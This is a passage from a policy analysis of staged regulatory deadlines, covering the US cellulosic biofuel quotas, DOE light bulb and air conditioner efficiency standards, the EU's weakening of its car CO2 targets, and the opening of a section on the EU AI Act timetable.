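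That ruled out an excuse of the kind the hold-up models describe. If a lack of suitable pumps justified a lower quota, the fuel industry could lower its quota by not installing them.

The ruling still left EPA much of its discretion. EPA had cut 4.14 billion gallons from the 2016 total, but only 0.5 billion of that under the supply waiver. It cut the other 3.64 billion under its power to lower the wider quotas when cellulosic fuel falls short. The court confirmed that EPA has broad discretion in using this power and may consider weak demand. The shortage of cellulosic fuel therefore allowed EPA to relax the quotas for other fuels that companies knew how to make. The court also upheld the 2016 cellulosic forecast and the use of actual volumes for years that had already passed.

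The remedy was also slow. More than three years after the ruling, parties were still asking the court to enforce it, according to the Climate Litigation Database. EPA made up for the 2016 cut by adding 0.25 billion gallons to the quota in 2022 and the same amount in 2023, six and seven years late.

### Landfill gas counts as cellulosic fuel

In July 2014 EPA decided that vehicle fuel made from biogas could count as cellulosic. Biogas is mostly methane, which bacteria give off as they digest waste in landfills, sewage works and manure tanks. Much of that waste is paper, food and plants, so the gas comes from cellulose, as the act requires. Congress had hoped for a new industry that would turn grass and straw into liquid fuel, but landfills were already collecting biogas, and a company only had to clean and compress it for use in trucks and buses.

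The requirement rose from 0.8 million gallons for 2013 to 33 million for 2014 and 123 million for 2015. The Congressional Research Service finds that compressed and liquefied biogas has made up most of the cellulosic requirement since 2014, and nearly all of it in many of those years. Without the decision, the figures in the table would probably have stayed in the low tens of millions at best. Even with it, output in 2022 was about 4 percent of the statutory volume.

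Unlike most of the counting changes in the earlier cases, this one didn't reduce what refiners had to do. The requirement follows production, so counting more fuel raised it. But the rising totals since 2014 are weak evidence of whether the schedule produced the technology Congress wanted.

### The volumes since 2022

The statutory table ended in 2022. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld EPA's requirements for 2020 through 2022, rejecting challenges from producers who wanted higher volumes and refiners who wanted lower ones. EPA now sets the volumes itself. It must do so at least 14 months before they apply, and it must choose a cellulosic volume that it does not expect to have to waive.

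In mid-2023, EPA adopted cellulosic biofuel volumes of 0.84, 1.09 and 1.38 billion gallons for 2023, 2024 and 2025. It later cut the 2024 figure to 1.01 billion and the 2025 figure to 1.21 billion because production fell short. The next rule, announced in March 2026, was almost 17 months late. It requires 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027, slightly more than EPA had proposed, according to EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2026 requirement is a little lower than the original 2025 requirement.

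Biogas still supplies most of the volume, along with some ethanol from the fibre in corn kernels. In *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA expects the number of vehicles that can run on natural gas to be the main limit on biogas in both years. EPA explains that it set volumes for two years instead of three because longer forecasts are more likely to need correcting, and retroactive corrections undermine the certainty that setting volumes in advance is supposed to give. The biogas industry broadly welcomed the rule (BioCycle, 2026), but refiners challenged it in court in May (American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, *Petition for Review*, 2026).

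### What investors could count on

An investor deciding in 2008 whether to build a plant that would open in 2012 could not count on a shortage to keep prices high. The act called for 500 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2012 and several billion soon after. Without the escape clause, refiners would have had to pay almost any price for the little fuel on the market. But the clause meant that if few companies built plants, EPA would forecast little fuel and require little.

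The clause still gave investors some protection, because EPA had to include a working plant's expected output in its forecast, and refiners then had to buy that much fuel or pay for waiver credits. At 2025 prices, a producer could expect roughly $2.56 for a gallon of fuel and $1.91 for its RIN, plus whatever the RIN was worth toward the other quotas. A plant that could make fuel for $4 a gallon would be profitable, but one that needed $6 would probably lose money whatever volume the statute named, so an investor who read the act closely would have given more weight to the $3.00 in the price formula than to the 16 billion gallons.

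Some companies did invest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015) dates the first commercial-scale plant, in Mississippi, to 2012. Its owner, KiOR, went bankrupt in 2014. Abengoa, DuPont and a joint venture called POET-DSM opened larger plants in Kansas and Iowa in 2014 and 2015, and all three had stopped commercial production by 2020. The German company Verbio bought DuPont's plant and converted it to make biogas.

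The evidence that the clause discouraged investment is weak. Producers complained that late rules and inaccurate forecasts put investors off, but they had an interest in saying so. The 2015 report lists uncertainty about how EPA would run the programme as one possible cause of the shortfall, along with changing tax incentives, oil prices and the difficulty of making the fuel. That difficulty was probably the biggest cause. The plants that opened had trouble running anywhere near capacity, and a firmer quota would not have solved their technical problems.

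Biogas producers faced the same late rules, cautious forecasts and limit on RIN prices, yet their output grew from 33 million gallons in 2014 to about 1.2 billion in 2025. The clause evidently did not deter companies that had a cheap and proven method. It may still have deterred the companies Congress most wanted to attract, which needed high early prices to pay for years of expensive learning.

According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the arrangement say that it gives producers adequate incentives and deals sensibly with shortfalls. They have a good case on refiners. Without the clause, refiners would have owed 100 million gallons in 2010 of a fuel that didn't exist, and Congress would very likely have repealed the schedule within a year or two. Refiners also couldn't easily abuse the clause, because it depends on what other companies produce, although a refiner can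 make a new plant harder to finance by refusing to sign long-term contracts.

But the clause also meant that Congress did not have to reconsider the schedule, as it had to reconsider the exhaust limits in 1977. Cellulosic biofuel production fell short of the schedule in all 13 years, by 15 billion gallons in the last, and Congress never had to decide whether to pay for the missing technology in some other way.

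## The light bulb standard with an automatic second stage

The 2007 act that set the biofuel volumes also set a staged schedule for light bulbs. The cellulosic fuel requirement fell to match production when producers made too little, but the light bulb schedule had an automatic default, a strict requirement that was supposed to take effect if the Department of Energy (DOE) did not finish an adequate rule in time. The default took effect in July 2022, more than two and a half years late, and shops could keep selling the old bulbs until August 2023.

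Congress had little reason to trust DOE to meet deadlines. A 1978 law had ordered the department to set efficiency standards for household appliances. By 1983 DOE had missed several deadlines and then decided that nine priority products needed no standards, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). In 1987 Congress stopped waiting and wrote the first standards into the statute.

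### What the two stages required

The first stage, from 2012 to 2014, cut the power ordinary bulbs could draw by a little over a quarter, starting with 100-watt bulbs. Manufacturers could meet it with halogen bulbs, a more efficient kind of incandescent.

The second stage was much harder to meet. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, or 13 per watt, and its halogen replacement gives about 17 per watt. The second stage required 45 lumens per watt, so a bulb as bright as the traditional one could draw at most 18 watts. Compact fluorescent and LED bulbs passed easily, but no incandescent bulb passed, and the manufacturers' association NEMA conceded that its members had not been able to develop one that would, according to Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*.

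The act gave DOE until 1 January 2017 to publish its own rule, which would leave manufacturers three years to prepare. If DOE failed to complete the rule as directed, or if the rule saved less energy than a minimum of 45 lumens per watt would, the act required DOE to prohibit sales of bulbs below that minimum from 1 January 2020. The act also let California and Nevada start two years early.

### A spending ban instead of repeal

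In July 2011 a bill to repeal the bulb standards won a majority in the House of Representatives, but not the two-thirds that the chosen procedure required. Opponents then used a budget law to bar DOE from spending money to implement or enforce the first stage, but the standard itself stayed in the statute.

A spending ban is easier to pass than a repeal because it is part of a budget that the government needs to stay open. But Congress has to keep renewing it, which it did in this case until May 2017.

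The ban had little effect on the first stage. Manufacturers had already prepared, and they stopped making the old bulbs roughly on schedule. They also had to consider the states, since the California Energy Commission argued that state attorneys general could enforce the standards whatever DOE did.

DOE concluded that the funding ban also stopped it from analysing standards for incandescent bulbs, so it could not complete the rule that the act required for the second stage. In March 2016 it announced that this would trigger the default, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022). The ban therefore led, at least on paper, to the strict standard, whereas with an ordinary deadline it would have left the old standard in place.

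### How DOE stopped the default, and then applied it

On 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, DOE published two rules that widened the definition of an ordinary bulb to include most candle-shaped, globe and reflector bulbs. The wider definition covered about 5.8 billion bulbs in American sockets and was due to take effect on the same day as the default. NEMA sued, and DOE settled by agreeing to collect more data on incandescent bulbs.

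In September 2019 the Trump administration withdrew the wider definition and announced that nothing had triggered the default. It relied on one sentence in the act, which required DOE to publish a final rule by 1 January 2017 if it determined that the standards for incandescent bulbs should change. Because DOE had never made that determination, the administration argued, it had no deadline to miss and had not triggered the default. In December DOE decided that stricter standards for incandescents were not economically justified, and said that this settled the matter.

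On this reading, DOE could have held off the default forever by never deciding, which makes little sense for a provision meant to guard against inaction. DOE rejected the reading in its 2022 rule for a related reason. California and Nevada could apply the new standard from January 2018, and manufacturers there needed to know the outcome by January 2017 to prepare. DOE also admitted that its 2019 analysis had considered only incandescents, although the act required it to consider a 45-lumen minimum for ordinary bulbs of every kind.

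Fifteen states, New York City, the District of Columbia and six advocacy groups challenged the 2019 decisions in the federal appeals court in New York. The parties finished their written arguments, but the court put the case on hold in March 2021, after the Biden administration had begun to reconsider the decisions. The court never heard the case, so no judge has ruled on what triggers the default.

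In December 2021 DOE proposed applying the default, and in May 2022 it adopted the rule, together with the wider definition. Because Congress had already chosen the number, DOE did not have to show that the standard was economically justified. But the act banned sales, whereas most appliance standards apply only to newly made products, so DOE had to deal with bulbs already in shops. Retailers said they held 6 to 12 months of stock. DOE therefore phased in enforcement, and shops had to stop selling the old bulbs in August 2023, according to Inside Lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026).

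The second stage took legal effect about two years and seven months late, and reached the shops three years and seven months late. California's energy commission and two consumer groups estimated that each further month of delay would cost households nearly $300 million. NEMA thought such estimates were too high, because buyers were switching to LEDs anyway.

The delay also shows that manufacturers may not prepare for a stage they doubt will take effect. In a survey for New York's energy agency, which the state attorneys general cited to the Department of Energy, manufacturers said they expected stricter standards but would not change their products until they were highly certain the standards would take effect. They can't be that certain of a default that depends on a disputed reading of a statute.

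### The air conditioner case

The 1987 appliance law also contains an anti-backsliding clause, so DOE may tighten an efficiency standard but not weaken it. The clause came from a compromise between appliance manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

Its main test in court concerned central air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, SEER, is the cooling delivered over a season, in British thermal units, divided by the electricity used, in watt-hours. Congress had set a minimum of 10 for the most common type. DOE was supposed to decide by January 1994 whether to raise it, but did not publish a rule raising it to 13 until 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. The new minimum was to apply from January 2006. A house that needs 24 million British thermal units of cooling a year would use 2,400 kilowatt-hours at a rating of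 10 and about 1,850 at 13.

Eleven days later DOE postponed the rule's formal effective date without asking for comments. It delayed the rule again, and in May 2002 lowered the standard from 13 to 12. At 12, the same house would use 2,000 kilowatt-hours. NRDC, two consumer groups and ten states sued. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NRDC v. Abraham*, DOE argued that it could decide when the clause began to apply to a new standard, and could lower the standard until then.

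In January 2004 the court ruled that the clause protects a standard once it is published, even if manufacturers have years left to comply. BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004) reported that DOE and the manufacturers had threatened to appeal but decided against it. The standard took effect on its original date.

The clause held here against both an unwilling agency and much of the industry, probably because of two differences from the bulb case. First, DOE had published an unconditional number for air conditioners, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a trigger had been met. Second, there was time to go to court. The ruling came 20 months after DOE weakened the standard and two years before manufacturers had to comply. In the bulb case, DOE blocked the default less than four months before its start date, so even a quick victory for the states would have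 come too late. The states cited the air conditioner ruling throughout their *GSL Definition State Brief*, but it could not restore the missed start date.

The clause has several limits. It protects only standards that already exist, so it did not stop DOE from missing its 1994 deadline by seven years. DOE can also keep a standard and decline to enforce it. In May 2026 the department said it would not seek penalties for commercial water heaters made in the first year of a new standard due that October. The clause also doesn't protect a rule from judges who find fault with it. In August 2026 a court ordered DOE to reconsider its 2024 standard for ovens, stoves and cooktops, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*. Congress can also override or repeal the clause.

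### Cheap LEDs or a firm law

When Congress passed the act in 2007, hardly anyone sold LED bulbs for household lamps. In 2012 Philips offered one that could replace a 60-watt bulb for about $50. It used 10 watts, so someone who used it three hours a day and paid 12 cents a kilowatt-hour saved about $6.60 a year and needed more than seven years to recover the price. The American manufacturer Cree sold a similar bulb for about $13 in 2013. By 2019 shops sold basic LED bulbs in multipacks for around $2 each, and a buyer with the same yearly saving could recover that price in under four months.

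LED sales rose as prices fell. LEDs had a negligible share of the market in 2012, but by the autumn of 2019 they made up roughly 70 percent of ordinary bulb sales, according to NEMA. Figures that Californian utilities gave DOE suggest a slower change. Incandescents and halogens still had 33 percent of the national market for standard pear-shaped bulbs in 2020, and the industry expected that share to fall to 23 percent by the third quarter of 2021. Sales also varied widely by place. LEDs accounted for 73 percent of New York's sales in 2020, but in some places more than half the bulbs sold were still inefficient. The default standard therefore still had inefficient bulbs to remove from the market, though far fewer than Congress could have expected in 2007.

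The schedule may have caused part of the fall in prices. The act created a prize for an efficient replacement bulb, which Philips won, and the coming limits gave manufacturers a reason to invest. But LEDs also improved because companies put them in telephones and television screens, and other countries were phasing out incandescents too. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the fall the American law caused.

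Low cost clearly wasn't enough to make the government enforce the second stage. LEDs were already cheap in 2019, when DOE refused to apply the default. DOE had analyzed whether better incandescents were worthwhile, and if LEDs don't count as a replacement, a minimum of 45 lumens per watt looks like a ban. Project 21, a conservative group, later cited the 2019 finding as evidence that the default would raise the price of an incandescent to about $8.10. A household that simply wanted light could comply by buying an LED for about $2.

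The legal form wasn't enough either, since an agency that opposed the default had been able to interpret the statute so that it didn't apply. But the form made that decision easy to reverse. The next administration could apply the number already in the statute within five months of proposing to, without defending the economics or giving manufacturers another three years. LEDs were also cheap, so few people had much reason to resist. By 2022 NEMA and GE Lighting were mostly asking for more time to clear their stock.

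If LEDs had still cost $50 in 2022, the law would have required the same ban, but Congress would very probably have intervened, as it did for carmakers in 1977. The low price therefore seems to have mattered more than the legal form in whether the second stage survived, with the legal form mattering more in how quickly it came back. The air conditioner standard is better evidence that legal form can matter by itself, because a court imposed the stricter number on an agency that didn't want it.

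### The 2028 standard and the deregulation programme

DOE issued the next bulb standard on 19 April 2024, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Light Bulbs*. From July 2028, the most common bulbs must produce more than 120 lumens per watt, so an 800-lumen bulb must draw less than 7 watts. This rules out compact fluorescents and less efficient LEDs.

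The second Trump administration had not changed this standard by mid-2026. In February 2025 DOE briefly delayed new rules on how laboratories test bulbs but kept the compliance date. In May 2025 it proposed to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, including efficiency standards for more than a dozen types of appliance. DOE had eliminated none of those standards by early autumn 2026, according to The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described DOE as considering the cutbacks.

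The anti-backsliding clause is one obstacle to weakening the standard, but DOE now argues that it only stops the department from going below the levels Congress wrote into the statute. For bulbs, that would let DOE cut the 2028 standard from 120 lumens per watt to 45, but no lower. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) finds that the air conditioner ruling seems to conflict with parts of DOE's narrow reading, though another court's decision gives DOE some support on water use. No court has yet ruled on the new argument.

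Manufacturers are another obstacle. They and their trade associations filed more than 30 comments against the 2025 proposals to rescind standards, and none in favour. Trade groups said their members had already invested in efficient products and would be at a disadvantage if the rules were repealed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*. Some feared a flood of cheap imports.

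Congress has been more effective than DOE at undoing efficiency standards. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions repealing three others, for gas tankless water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. Congress passed them under the Congressional Review Act, which it also used against California's car rule. That act applies only to recent rules. DOE had issued the three standards in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but the bulb standard was too old. A House bill would repeal the standards for incandescent bulbs. In August 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would let DOE weaken standards in some circumstances, for example to keep out foreign competitors, but it had no cosponsors by early autumn.

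DOE has also tried to make future standards harder to adopt, which the clause does not forbid. Under a July 2026 proposal, a new standard would normally have to cut a product's national energy use by 10 percent over 30 years, or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units. Inside Lighting's *DOE Proposal Could Slow the Pace of Lighting Energy Standards* (2026) reports that this test would have stopped 30 of DOE's 86 past rules, although those 30 produced less than a tenth of the energy savings. The proposal would leave existing bulb standards alone.

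A separate presidential order of April 2025 could go further. It tells DOE to put expiry dates on regulations issued under several laws, including the 1987 appliance law and the 2007 energy act, so that each regulation lapses unless the department extends it. The automatic default would then run in the other direction, removing requirements when DOE does nothing. DOE issued a rule to start adding expiry dates in May 2026 and withdrew it on 9 July after objections, but a nearly identical proposal remains open, according to The National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. The order applies only as far as the law permits, and no court has decided whether the anti-backsliding clause would let an efficiency standard expire this way.

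## The EU's CO2 targets for new cars

The European Union began to rewrite the last stage of its CO2 targets for new cars nine years before that stage was due, whereas DOE blocked the light bulb default only shortly before its due date. The law still requires new cars to emit no CO2 from 2035, which in practice ends the sale of petrol and diesel models. The European Commission (which drafts EU laws), the French and German governments and a committee of the European Parliament all want to require less than a 100% cut in emissions, and they disagree mainly about how much less.

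### The law as adopted

The targets apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer registers in a year, so it can sell high-emission cars if it also sells enough electric ones. *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (EUR-Lex, 2019) requires this average to fall by 15 percent from 2025 (to 93.6 grams per kilometre), 55 percent from 2030 (to 49.5 grams) and 100 percent from 2035 (to zero), compared with a 2021 baseline of about 110 grams. For vans, the cuts are 15, 50 and 100 percent.

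A manufacturer that misses its target pays

fine = grams over the target × €95 × number of new cars registered

A company that sells a million cars averaging 10 grams over its target therefore owes a fine of €950 million. It can avoid the fine by forming a pool with another manufacturer, since the law then treats the two as one. In practice, a company with too few electric cars pays one with plenty to pool with it.

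A 2023 amendment added the 2035 stage, and Parliament approved it by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*. The amendment also raised the 2030 cuts, which had been 37.5 percent for cars and 31 percent for vans. Governments were already negotiating an exception to the 2035 stage before it became law. Germany held up the final vote among governments until the Commission promised to find a way to register cars after 2035 if they run only on synthetic fuel.

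### How the earlier stages went

The EU first set a binding target in 2009, after carmakers had missed a voluntary one. It required new cars to average 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015, and the industry met it two years early. Much of the reported reduction did not occur on the road, because the official figures came from laboratory tests and manufacturers had become very good at getting low results in them. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 percent for cars sold in 2001 and about 42 percent for those sold in 2015.

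The next target, 95 grams, applied from 2020. Average emissions rose from about 118 grams in 2016 to 122 in 2019, as buyers switched from diesel to petrol and chose heavier cars, but dropped to about 108 in 2020. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose from under 4 percent of sales in 2019 to 11 percent in 2020. Pandemic subsidies helped, but the timing suggests that companies held back their electric models until the sales counted toward the target.

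Nearly every large manufacturer complied with the 95-gram target, although new cars averaged 108 grams. The counting rules closed most of the gap. In 2020, companies could leave out the 5 percent of their cars with the highest emissions. Each car below 50 grams also counted as two, but this could lower a company's average by no more than 7.5 grams over three years.

The fines turned out much smaller than expected. PA Consulting had predicted that the 13 largest carmakers would owe €14.5 billion. Volkswagen, which missed its 2020 target by about half a gram, set aside just over €100 million. But fines were only part of the cost. Fiat Chrysler paid Tesla hundreds of millions of euros to pool emissions with it, and taxpayers paid for purchase subsidies, which in Germany reached €6,000 a car.

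### Three years instead of one

The 2025 stage looked expensive because electric cars were selling badly in 2024. Germany had abruptly ended its subsidy in December 2023, and sales of fully electric cars there fell 27 percent the following year. In September 2024 Luca de Meo, who then led both Renault and the manufacturers' association ACEA, warned of fines of €15 billion.

New cars averaged about 107 grams in 2023, 13.4 grams above the 2025 target. At €95 per gram for each of 10.5 million cars a year, the fines would come to about €13 billion. His warning was therefore roughly right if carmakers changed nothing about the cars they sold, but the fine was meant to prompt such changes.

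At the beginning of April 2025, the Commission proposed letting manufacturers meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027, instead of in each year. Parliament passed the proposal unchanged on 8 May under an urgent procedure, as reported in Agence Europe's *Like EU Council, European Parliament approves proposal on CO2 emissions*. The vote was 458 to 101. Governments gave their final approval before the end of the month.

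Suppose a company has a target of 93.6 grams and sells a million cars a year. If it averaged 103.6 grams in 2025, it would have owed €950 million under the old rule. Now it owes nothing, provided it makes up the 10 grams by the end of 2027. If it does, little is lost, because the total over three years is the same. But if the company also exceeds the target by 10 grams in 2026, it has to get down to 73.6 grams in 2027, a cut of 29 percent in one year. It would then have a much stronger case that the target had become impossible, and if it still missed the target, it would owe the fine for all three years at once.

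Some members of Parliament voted for the change reluctantly. Mohammed Chahim, a Dutch social democrat, said manufacturers "must see this as their last warning" (Damiani, *European Parliament approves urgent procedure for voting on flexibility measures*). The Commission proposed weakening the 2035 target seven months later.

Because of the averaging, nobody can judge the 2025 stage until the figures for 2027 come in, but fully electric cars rose from 13.6 percent of EU sales in 2024 to about 17 percent in 2025. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) credited the original target, saying that carmakers had launched cheaper models to comply with it. T&E has an interest in this explanation, but electric car sales also jumped in the first year of the previous stage.

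### From 100 percent to 87.5

In December 2025, under pressure from Germany, Italy and the manufacturers, the Commission proposed lowering the required cut for 2035 from 100 percent to 90 percent. Companies would have to make up for the remaining 10 percent with credits for low-carbon steel or renewable fuels, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling*.

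For months governments could not agree on the proposal. In June 2026 France and six other countries opposed weakening the rules further. A change needs the support of 15 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population, and France alone has about 15 percent. Then in mid-October France and Germany announced a joint position, a cut of 90 percent with nothing required for the other 10. In return, according to *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026), Germany would back strict "Buy European" rules for public subsidies and contracts, which France had long wanted. A schedule is harder to abandon when other governments can block changes to it, but those governments can also trade away their opposition for something else they want.

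Parliament's Environment Committee went further on 4 November, voting 48 to 30, with two abstentions, for a cut of 87.5 percent. Credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU would cover up to 7.5 percentage points more, and companies would owe nothing for the last 5. The Brussels Times also gives the committee's figures for vans.

| Required cut | Law in force | Commission, December 2025 | Environment Committee, November 2026 |
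|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2030 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Cars, 2035 | 100 | 90, plus 10 in credits | 87.5, plus up to 7.5 in credits |
| Vans, 2030 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Vans, 2035 | 100 | 90, plus 10 in credits | 80, plus up to 7.5 in credits |

*Percentage cut in average emissions compared with 2021*

The committee's 2030 figure for vans is only slightly above the 31 percent that the EU adopted in 2019. An earlier draft by Massimiliano Salini, the Italian conservative in charge of the legislation, would have set the figure at 30 percent, according to the EPP Group's *Ending combustion engine ban takes key step*.

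A cut of 87.5 percent leaves an average of about 13.8 grams per kilometre. If every car with an engine emitted 110 grams, such cars could make up one in eight sales. If they were mostly plug-in hybrids with an official figure of 40 grams, they could make up more than a third. This is why T&E's estimates of the share of cars with engines range from about 30 to 39 percent, and reach 50 percent if carmakers switch to electric cars with a small petrol engine as a generator. The Institut Mobilités en Transition, a French research institute, estimates that 68 percent of new cars would be fully electric in 2035, according to Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile*.

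The steel credits also do little to offset cars' exhaust emissions for as long as the Emissions Trading System's cap determines total emissions. Steelworks already need allowances under that system, so if a steelmaker emits less because a carmaker pays it to, another company can use the allowances it no longer needs. The credits may still help to finance cleaner steelworks, and they would give steelmakers a reason to defend the revision. The steelmakers' association EUROFER welcomed the committee's vote and counts about 60 planned or current projects that need customers, according to SteelOrbis' *European Parliament committee approves low-carbon steel credits for carmakers, EUROFER welcomes decision* (2026).

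The planned end of the combustion engine is still EU law, although Chancellor Merz called it "history" after his deal with France. Parliament had tentatively scheduled its full vote for 14 December 2026, according to ClubAlfa's *UE, cambia il piano sul 2035 e si riapre il futuro*, and governments were expected to settle their own position the same month. Neither had voted by early December. In late November the Irish government, which chairs the talks among governments, circulated a compromise text that kept the Commission's 90 percent figure for the time being, according to l'Adige's *Sul tavolo dei Paesi Ue più flessibilità su target auto 2030*. The text did not settle how to treat steel or cars that run only on renewable fuel, which the committee wants to count as zero-emission. Once both sides have a position, they still have to negotiate a common text, and the 100 percent targets for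 cars and vans remain in force until they adopt one, as Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026) points out.

### The same target with fewer electric cars

Every version keeps the 55 percent cut for cars in 2030, but the cut would require less than it does now. The committee wants a small electric car built in the EU, up to 4.2 metres long, to count as 1.4 cars in a company's average. Certain highly efficient electric cars built in the EU would count as 1.2.

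Take a company that sells 100,000 cars and has a target of 50 grams, close to the real figure for 2030. Its petrol cars emit 120 grams and its electric ones none. If e is the share of electric cars and m the multiplier, its official average is

average = 120 × (1 − e) / ((1 − e) + m × e)

| Multiplier on its electric cars | Electric cars it must sell | Official average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
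| 1 | 58,333 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 53,846 | 50 | 55.4 |
| 1.4 | 50,000 | 50 | 60 |

With the higher multiplier, the company can sell 8,333 more petrol cars and exceed the target by a fifth while officially meeting it. The real effect would be smaller, because imported electric cars and larger EU-built ones that don't qualify as highly efficient would earn no bonus. The Irish text would add a second bonus for all other electric cars built in the EU. The multiplier is meant to make small European electric cars worth building, but a subsidy could do the same without changing how emissions are counted.

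Plug-in hybrids offer another way to change how emissions are counted. Their official emissions depend on a "utility factor", the share of driving assumed to use the battery. A hybrid that emits 150 grams on petrol has an official figure of 30 if that share is 80 percent, and 67.5 if it is 55 percent. In 2024 the Commission concluded from data on cars in use that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, and the EU had scheduled corrections to the factor. The committee would freeze the factor until the end of 2029, but only for hybrids that are built in Europe, can drive 120 kilometres on the battery, and have a device that cuts their power after 750 kilometres without charging.

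Averaging emissions over several years and saving credits would also make the 2030 targets easier to meet. Under the committee's text, manufacturers would have to meet their car targets on average over 2029 to 2031, and their van targets on average over 2025 to 2029 and again over 2030 to 2034. The first van period has already begun.

### What carmakers say it costs

The 2030 stage is much steeper than the one before it. A company that met the 2025 target exactly and then made no further cuts would exceed the 2030 target by about 44 grams per kilometre and owe almost €4,200 for every car it sold. About a fifth of new cars in the EU are now electric, according to Dekarbo update's *EU couvá od zákazu spalovacích motorů*. The Institut Mobilités en Transition puts the share needed in 2030 at 36 percent, even with the proposed relief.

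In August 2025 ACEA's president and the head of the parts suppliers' association told the Commission in a letter that the targets for 2030 and 2035 were "simply no longer feasible". They blamed dependence on Asian batteries, patchy charging networks, expensive electricity and American tariffs. ACEA cautiously welcomed the Environment Committee's vote but called the changes for cars "too limited in scope and duration", according to Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30*.

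Jobs may matter more to governments than any of this. Volkswagen agreed with its unions in late 2024 to cut 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030. The state of Lower Saxony owns a fifth of Volkswagen, and its premier called the Franco-German deal a strong signal for the industry, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Automobilindustrie*. But the weaker rules could themselves eliminate up to 185,000 jobs by 2035, leaving employment 6 percent below its 2025 level, according to an ICCT study reported by Primary Ignition. The ICCT had already called the 2025 averaging a setback.

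The disagreement is largely about Chinese competition. ACEA's members say they need the profits from petrol cars and hybrids to pay for the switch to electric cars. T&E and the German Greens expect companies to use the extra time to put off cheap electric models, just as Chinese manufacturers start to build such cars inside the EU. Unlike the carbon price on chemical plants, the CO2 targets apply to every company that sells cars in the EU, but Chinese companies find them easier to meet because they already make electric cars cheaply. Relief from the targets doesn't change that advantage, and a European company that still can't match its Chinese competitors in 2035 will have a new reason to ask for more relief. However, the critics can't show that a company losing money on every small electric car would have found a way to break even under a firmer target.

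### The companies that had prepared

Volvo Cars and Polestar, which belong to the Chinese group Geely, were the clearest opponents of relief among carmakers. In early 2025 Volvo argued that last-minute changes should not disadvantage companies that had prepared. That September both companies signed an open letter from more than 150 executives in the electric-car business asking the Commission to keep the 2035 target. A year earlier, however, Volvo had dropped its own plan to sell only electric cars by 2030.

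Both had money at stake because they had agreed to pool with Mercedes for 2025, while Tesla pooled with Stellantis, Toyota and Ford. A surplus is worth most to a competitor that faces a fine this year, so companies had less need to buy one once they could wait until 2027. In the debate on averaging, the Danish member of Parliament Per Clausen said it would penalise companies that had invested in electric cars.

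In September 2024 the chief executive of Stellantis, Carlos Tavares, opposed any delay to the targets, arguing that everybody had known the rules for years and that his company was ready to compete under them. He left that December, and Stellantis soon joined the companies asking for relief. A prepared company can help to keep a stage in force, as Honda did in the 1970s, but it may withdraw its support if its strategy changes.

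Much of the investment is harder to reverse. ClubAlfa reports that almost €200 billion has already been committed in Europe to electric cars, batteries and charging points. According to Dekarbo update, the Greens complain that going back and forth on the targets undermines the certainty these investments depend on.

### A review that came early

The law required the Commission to review the 2035 target in 2026. The review had to consider technical progress, particularly in plug-in hybrids, and the importance of an "economically viable and socially fair transition". After meeting carmakers in September 2025, the Commission brought the review forward to the end of that year and published its proposal on 16 December.

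California's reviews every two years had given carmakers a similar chance to reopen their quota. Under the European clause, the 100 percent target would at least stay if the Commission, Parliament or governments did nothing. But the clause also gave opponents a date to aim for and a list of arguments that would count. The Commission had to assess whether the transition was viable, but it did not have to consider whether companies had tried to prepare. A company that has been slow to prepare can help to make the transition look unviable.

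The review helped those who wanted relief, but they didn't strictly need it. The 2025 averaging passed in two months outside any review, and it would have passed just as quickly without a review clause in the law. The stages depended on how many governments were willing to defend them, and that number fell when France made its deal.

The advantage of an early review is that carmakers learn about a weaker 2035 target while they can still change their plans, unlike the American companies that had to wait until August 1977 for their 1978 limits. But carmakers also know that the Commission must report on progress every two years. The next report is due by the end of 2027, when the averaging period closes and the Commission starts to work out who owes a fine.

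## The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply. The act, in force since August 2024, is the first large AI law with a staged schedule. Each date in the schedule extends the law to another group of systems or adds another group of duties. The act does not limit how capable a system may be, but companies must avoid a short list of banned practices and do the required testing, documentation and monitoring.

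### The original dates

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's original timetable. The bans, such as the one on scoring citizens by their social behaviour, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due on 2 August 2026, including the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. The rules for AI built into products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices, were due on 2 August 2027.

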